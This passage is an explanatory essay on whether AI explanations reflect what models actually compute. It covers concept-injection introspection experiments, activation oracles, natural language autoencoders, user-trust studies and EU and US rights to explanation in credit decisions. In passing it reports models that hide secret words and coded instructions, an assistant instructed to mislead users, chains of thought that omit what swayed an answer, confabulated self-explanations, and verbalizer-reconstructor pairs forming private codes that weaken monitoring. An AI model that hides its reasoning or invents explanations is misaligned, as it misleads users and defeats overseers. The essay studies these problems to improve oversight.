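The design of these networks guarantees the first premise, and the experiments on rhyming couplets support the second. The third is at least plausible. Users sometimes put words into a model's reply to get around its safeguards, so a model might benefit from checking whether a word in its reply was one it had been about to write.

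The dispute is mostly about the fourth kind of explanation. A model can describe itself accurately by repeating what people have written about language models, or by reading its own output. In one experiment, a model correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that later work traced this success to surface cues in the text, which any reader could use.

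Accuracy therefore can't settle whether a model has access to its own workings, but two kinds of experiment can help. Researchers can change a model's internal activity while keeping the text the same, and see whether its report changes. They can also give another model the same information and training, and see whether it describes the first model equally well. One comparison of the second kind found evidence against such access. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

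Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard, requiring evidence that the model represents its own states as states and does not merely respond to them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would detect tampering reliably but would not meet this standard.

The weaker standard may be enough for explanation. A smoke alarm is useful even though it has no concept of smoke. Similarly, a user who asks whether a hint affected the answer needs a report that depends on whether the hint did, and has less need to know whether the model has a higher-order representation of that fact.

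### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the best-known experiments that change a model's activity directly. He worked with several Claude models at Anthropic. The main experiment went as follows:

1. He asked the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "bread", and recorded its internal activity just before it replied. Subtracting the average for other words left a list of numbers, or vector, that represented the concept.
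2. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. While the model processed the question and replied, he added the vector to its activity at one layer.
4. He counted a trial as a success if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before mentioning the concept.

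The order in the last step matters because a model that has already written three sentences about bread could detect its fixation on the topic by reading them, as anyone else could.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one. Sometimes the model denied noticing anything in a reply the injection had clearly influenced. When the injected concept was "ocean", it replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

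Lindsey tested several more mundane explanations. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, he asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the vectors did not make it say yes more often. To check whether the model claimed detections because doing so let it talk about the concept, he used a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Vectors of random numbers had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

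Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary explanation. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activity while it read the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activity.

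The model also made up a reason for having thought of bread. The researcher had caused the thought, but the model explained it by a connection with the sentence, much like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. A single reply can thus contain both a claim that depends on the model's internal state and an invented explanation, and the wording doesn't show which is which.

### Apples, cows and other controls

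Other researchers soon repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed a detection in up to 54% of coherent trials and Llama in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model claimed a detection in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

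Naming the concept was much harder, and neither model ever did so correctly more than 14% of the time. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, we would expect related mistakes, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

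Their controls also show how easily injection distorts answers. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it said yes about another model as often as about itself, so the researchers relied on layers where it said yes clearly more often about itself. *Latent Introspection* (2026) had a similar problem. Injection raised the probability of a "yes" to the question about injected thoughts by as much as 39%, but in several conditions the answers to confusing questions unrelated to introspection shifted even more.

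Singh and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activity" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. So they added trials in which they left the network unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these as injections too. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when they were given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test doesn't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

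*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found more than a bias towards "yes" inside Gemma-3-27B. Some features respond to a disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Largely separate parts of the network name the concept, which fits the errors about apples. The model could detect disturbances only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model may therefore have failed to report some disturbances because training made it reluctant to claim any thoughts.

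*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also altered a model's hidden activity without changing the visible text, and found components that affect whether the model reports the change and where it says the change occurred. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls for this kind of evidence because accurate behaviour alone often can't establish introspection.

I therefore accept that some reports depend on internal activity, at least those about whether something is unusual. The evidence that models have access to the content of that activity is weaker. Opus 4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, so its 20% score may be out of date. Even a perfect score would leave the user's question mostly unanswered, because noticing a planted concept is very different from reporting why a model diagnosed meningitis.

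### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made the second kind of comparison. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What sort of text makes a given internal feature active?
- How would the output change if researchers replaced part of the internal activity with activity from another run?
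- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint in the prompt?

Researchers can check the answers by running the experiments. The last question is especially relevant to trace explanations, since it asks for exactly what models left out in the hint experiments. These are the percentages of answers about Qwen3-8B that were completely correct:

| Model giving the explanation | Replacing internal activity | Removing the hint |
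|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Qwen explained itself better than Llama did, and the gap was largest for hints. Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed in roughly half. So the model could access this information but did not report it until the researchers trained it to.

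The results for features suggest that the advantage depends less on a model explaining itself. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a judge gave the model's own descriptions 76 out of 100 and those of its close relative Llama-3-8B 77. Qwen scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, but reached 74 when the researchers first trained a connection that aligned its internal activity with the target's. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the describing model and the target. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues objected to earlier work on the grounds that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them, and a model resembles itself most.

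If that is right, an outside observer with a close enough copy of the system could report on it just as accurately, so the system's access to itself isn't privileged in the philosophers' sense. This matters less to users, because an accurate explanation is useful whichever network produced it.

There are two other limits. Training changed the explainer but not the target, so the trained Qwen was describing the model as it was before training. It may also have answered the question about hints by working out what it would do without one. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier study, in which models predicted their own behaviour. A good prediction about another run can show that the hint mattered, but not the steps by which it affected the answer.

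### Models that read another model's activity

Instead of relying on self-report, researchers can also train one model to read another's internal activity. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025), a trained copy of the target model receives a question in English and the target's activity, inserted at marked places in the prompt. The copy was trained on about a million examples, such as questions about the target's instructions and about nearby text.

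The researchers tested these oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. The oracles did better than earlier methods of examining the network, but they were still often wrong. Some of the models gave hints about a word without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. Other models followed a coded instruction that they would not reveal, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

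Its successes can also be hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and then answer from that text, which anyone with the prompt could read directly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

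*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use questions. Two models are trained together. The verbalizer turns a vector of activity h into an English description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖². If the reconstructor can recover the activity from the description alone, the description must contain information about it. The trained systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

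The researchers tested the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activity, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

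Many of the details in such descriptions are false, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for public models. They found that between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

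Yet the same descriptions were informative enough that a separate model, seeing only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. This is because training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activity, whether or not the description is true. A description that gives three wrong names still conveys that the text is about somebody's real name. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their own version of the method limited the increase but did not remove the problem.

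Critics have found the same weakness by other methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. This showed that the two models could communicate, but not that the descriptions were good. In a controlled setting, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalizers and reconstructors develop private codes, in which the reconstruction depends on false wording. This resembles the machine-only synonym "lack", which worked on a model but would have misled a person.

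The error rates don't directly measure how often the descriptions misreport what the model represents, because Lek and colleagues compared the claims with the text, not with the activity itself. A correct report that the model planned to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if no rabbit had yet appeared in the text, though this can't excuse the invented names.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. Suppose a physician asks why a model rated a particular infection as likely, and several descriptions in a row mention steroids. That would be a reason to think the model had represented the patient's medication. To find out whether that representation affected the diagnosis, someone would still have to change it and see whether the diagnosis changed, as the researchers did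 with the mouse.

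## What users and courts ask for

Most people who use an AI system cannot examine its activity or records, so they have to judge an explanation by reading it. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested how three of the four kinds affect such readers. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered trace, justification and strategic explanations. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

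Gregor and Benbasat also expect justifications to persuade, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In that model, data support a claim only if a further statement connects them, and that statement may itself need support. Suppose a company's customers are paying later than last year, and a program concludes from this that the company has set aside too little for bad debts. An auditor who already knows about the late payments may still doubt that late payers tend to default, and only a justification addresses that doubt.

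The study had only twenty participants, all auditors, and it measured what they came to believe, not whether they were right. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, a persuasive explanation for a bad decision could also go unnoticed longest.

### When people ask

Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, analysed what people said aloud while using a financial analysis system. The users asked for explanations when something in the output looked anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in how they used them.

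Gregor and Benbasat's review adds two other occasions, when users want to learn and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part in solving the problem. It also finds that people don't use explanations that take too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend that systems fit the text of explanations to the case at hand and show them automatically, or put them behind a link if showing them automatically would be too obtrusive.

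If people ask mainly about anomalies, they will question surprising answers that are right and overlook unsurprising ones that are wrong. Expertise probably changes what looks surprising. An analyst who knows an industry would question an odd debt ratio that a novice would accept. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues report in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that expertise affects which explanations people choose and why they seek them. They also point out that earlier experiments mostly used simulated systems that gave explanations only after making a recommendation. Such experiments are of little use for studying the questions people ask partway through a consultation, as physicians did with MYCIN's WHY command.

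Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer whether or not the user wants them, so users now rarely need to ask for an explanation. Users also no longer choose which kind of explanation they get, and by default it is nearly always a justification.

### Convincing people and helping them catch mistakes

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, proposed measuring four effects of explanations separately: how people use them, what they learn, how they perceive the system and how well they decide. Ye and Johnson's result concerns perception. Researchers can measure decisions by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept, as several recent experiments with language models did.

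In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, chosen because most people got them wrong in a pilot. An imaginary chatbot called Theta answered each question. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources. The explanations were justifications, because they argued that the answer was correct and did not report how a model had reached it.

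In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow the problems but mostly not enough to solve them. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

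*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eighty people in four groups on logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each person answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was wrong on four of them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also compared AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. The table gives the results of all four experiments as percentages. For Palod and colleagues, it uses the results for the argument written afterwards, and for Kim and colleagues, the results for answers without sources.

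| Experiment | Right answers accepted, no explanation | Right answers accepted, explanation | Errors caught, no explanation | Errors caught, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2 | 78.2 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | 60.4 | 74.0 | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9 | 74.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 62.5 | 89.2 | 27.5 | 47.5 |

In all four experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the correct answers. In three of them, people also caught slightly fewer errors, but the difference in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* could easily be chance, and the difference in Palod and colleagues' study was only about four judgements in a hundred. There is therefore stronger evidence that these explanations fail to help people catch errors than that they make people miss more of them.

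Whether such explanations help overall depends on how often the system is right. At the rates Kim and colleagues found, people using a chatbot that is right half the time would answer correctly 44.5% of the time without explanations and 47.7% with them. If the chatbot were right nine times in ten, the figures would be 62.7% and 72.1%, both below the 90% people would score by accepting every answer.

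### What makes an error visible

Links to sources worked better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, although people clicked a link only a little over a quarter of the time. When wrong answers came with an explanation as well as sources, acceptance was 76.9%.

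Some explanations did reveal errors. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none.

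Readers' ability to check the explanation may also account for Cohen and colleagues' better result. A logic question in the law school test contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage. The same researchers tested abstract visual puzzles with another 100 people and found no significant advantage for explanations. The group that read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, but the differences between groups could have been chance. In a smaller study with 27 people, accuracy on such puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence had risen. Even on the logic questions, people with explanations left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

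Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments for and against were the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures show a similar improvement for the chain of thought. People who read the chain of thought accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 percentage points. The gap was 20.8 points for arguments on both sides and 6.2 for answers alone. The group that read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, 46.9%. With 25 people in each group, none of these rankings is reliable.

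The same study found that people have trouble telling the kinds apart. Readers judged whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, which is a question about traces. They said yes for 83.0% of the arguments written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the chains of thought. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments, so they could not have been reports of how DeepSeek-R1 got its answers. Users who ask for a trace may be satisfied with a reconstructed explanation without realizing that it isn't a trace.

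*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the verdict. People who trusted the model more also noticed fewer flaws, though the correlation doesn't establish which caused which. Experience with a bad system only partly protects people from being misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received feedback on an assistant that researchers had instructed to mislead them. After four consistent errors, it still persuaded them 61% of the time.

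### A ten-euro phone contract

People turned down by a lender rarely get that kind of feedback, and the lender has little reason to volunteer an explanation that invites a dispute. European and American law therefore give people a right to certain information, whether or not it persuades them.

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet must do in practice.

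The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, says that the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The description must allow the person to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

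Most of this duty requires a trace explanation. The word "actually" excludes a reconstructed explanation, however sensible, unless it happens to match what the system did. A justification alone would not be enough either. "People with many short-term debts often default" may be sound, but the customer can't learn from it whether the firm counted her debts. The Court's point about algorithms applies to traces that nobody can read, such as a complete log of a neural network's multiplications.

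The customer needs definitions if she can't otherwise understand how the firm used her data. A strategic explanation is relevant if the procedure affected the result, for example if the system stopped at the first failed check, before it reached her savings. Whether different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual question, which the firm can answer by running the system again with that data.

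To comply, a firm would have to keep the data it used on the day, the version of the system, a record of how much each item contributed to the result, and a way to repeat the run. The current version may give a different answer. On the Dun & Bradstreet case, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes a negative automated rating, whereas *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the customer's credit score as good. A trace of the assessment would show which data and which step led to the refusal.

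Firms can object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. They must then show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot bar access to trade secrets as a general rule.

### Article 86 and its date

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that organisations base on output from certain high-risk AI systems. Under the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk,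 as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

The "main elements" call for a trace, though perhaps a less detailed one than the GDPR requires. Explaining the system's role also requires describing how the organisation uses the output. A bank might refuse everyone below a certain score, or an employee might weigh the score against other documents. The model's internal workings wouldn't show this, so the bank has to record what the employee saw, what else the employee considered and whether anyone could have overruled the score. Article 86 doesn't mention the reasons a rule is sound, and a justification alone wouldn't describe the system's role or the decision.

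The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it from someone else. A bank that receives only a number from its supplier can explain its own part in the decision but not the main elements behind the number. To explain those, it would need a contract that gives it the supplier's records for each case.

The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. BEUC wants official guidelines under which explanations would give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. This information might include whether the developers validated the system properly, which none of the four kinds of explanation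 covers.

The Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026, and Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, gave that date for Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment did not postpone it, and on paper it has applied since August 2026.

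But FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. An applicant could reply that the legislators listed the provisions they wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86. Both arguments are reasonable, so the right may have no practical effect before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities. A private bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might therefore avoid Article 86 for much longer.

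### Specific reasons in the United States

US lenders have a narrower duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses an application must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

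The lender must give a short trace. The commentary expressly does not require a justification, and one that cited factors the lender hadn't used would break the rule. Strategic and terminological explanations are optional, though a reason can mislead if the lender uses a word in an unusual sense. The lender needs a record of the factors it scored, how each affected the result, and how it chose the principal ones.

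The US regulator, the CFPB, amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. The amendments cover discrimination through apparently neutral policies, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but not reasons for refusal. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* lists the same three topics.

### One refused loan under three rules

The following case is invented. Marta, who teaches part-time and works as a freelance translator, applies for a loan. The lender's program calculates a score from her monthly stable income in euros (s), her missed payments in the last two years (m) and her years at her current address (y, up to 10):

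score = 30 + s/100 − 8m + y

Marta earns €2,000 a month from teaching and €1,200 from translation, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for three years. The program counts only salaries as stable income, so her score is 30 + 20 − 8 + 3 = 45. The lender requires 55 points, so it refuses her application.

The lender has a language model write the refusal letter, but gives it only Marta's application form and the outcome. The letter says a loan would be unwise because demand for translators is uncertain. Marta may well find this convincing, but the formula doesn't include her occupation, so the letter fails under all three rules and gives her nothing she could correct.

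The lender could have told her several other things. The table shows how well each would probably satisfy each rule if the same refusal occurred under it.

| What the lender could tell Marta | Kind | GDPR | Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your score was 45 and we require 55 | Trace of the last step only | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| We counted €2,000 of stable income and one missed payment against you | Trace | Needed, along with her address and how each item counted | Covers the main elements | Enough |
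| Stable income means salary only | Terminological | Needed to understand how the lender used her data | Probably needed for clarity | Optional |
| Another €1,000 of stable income would have been enough | Output of another run | May be appropriate | Not mentioned | Optional |
| We refuse anyone below 55 without further checks | Strategic | Part of the procedure | Needed, as it gives the system's role | Optional |
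| Freelance income often falls suddenly, and borrowers then miss payments | Justification | Not enough alone | Not enough alone | Optional |

The definition matters most to Marta, because she would have scored 57 and got the loan if her translation income had been included. If a letter cites only "insufficient income", she may think the lender has misread her earnings of €3,200.

Choosing the principal reasons takes some judgement even with a formula this simple. The missed payment lowered her score by eight points, but without it she would have scored 53 and still been refused. A lender that ranks factors by how many points they took off would cite both the payment and her income, while one that cites only changes that would have reversed the decision would leave the payment out. The commentary on Regulation B leaves the method to the lender. The lender should settle on one in advance so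 that it can't choose whichever reason sounds best.

If the program refuses Marta automatically, the GDPR right applies instead of Article 86. If an employee reads the score, looks at her tax returns and then refuses her, Article 86 becomes more important, subject to the doubts about its date, and the lender must be able to explain how the employee interpreted the score. The GDPR may still matter in that situation, because in the Dun & Bradstreet case the scoring firm owed the explanation even though the phone company made the decision.

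None of the three rules clearly requires the lender to defend ignoring freelance income. With a trace and a definition, Marta can show that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, or that her translation work is a salaried job. To argue that ignoring freelance income is unreasonable, she needs to know the lender's justification for it. The Court of Justice wants explanations to enable people to challenge decisions, which gives her an argument for asking, but it requires the lender to describe only what it did.

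Finally, suppose the language model had made the decision as well as written the letter. The lender could save its chain of thought, but as the hint experiments showed, that text may omit what decided the result. The lender could also change one detail, such as Marta's missed payment, and rerun the application several times, because a model's answers vary. This would show whether the missed payment mattered, but not how the model used it. A more cautious lender would have the model extract the figures from her documents and leave the decision to the formula. It would also have to record those figures, because if the model misread her salary as €1,000, the formula would produce an accurate trace of a calculation based on the wrong income.
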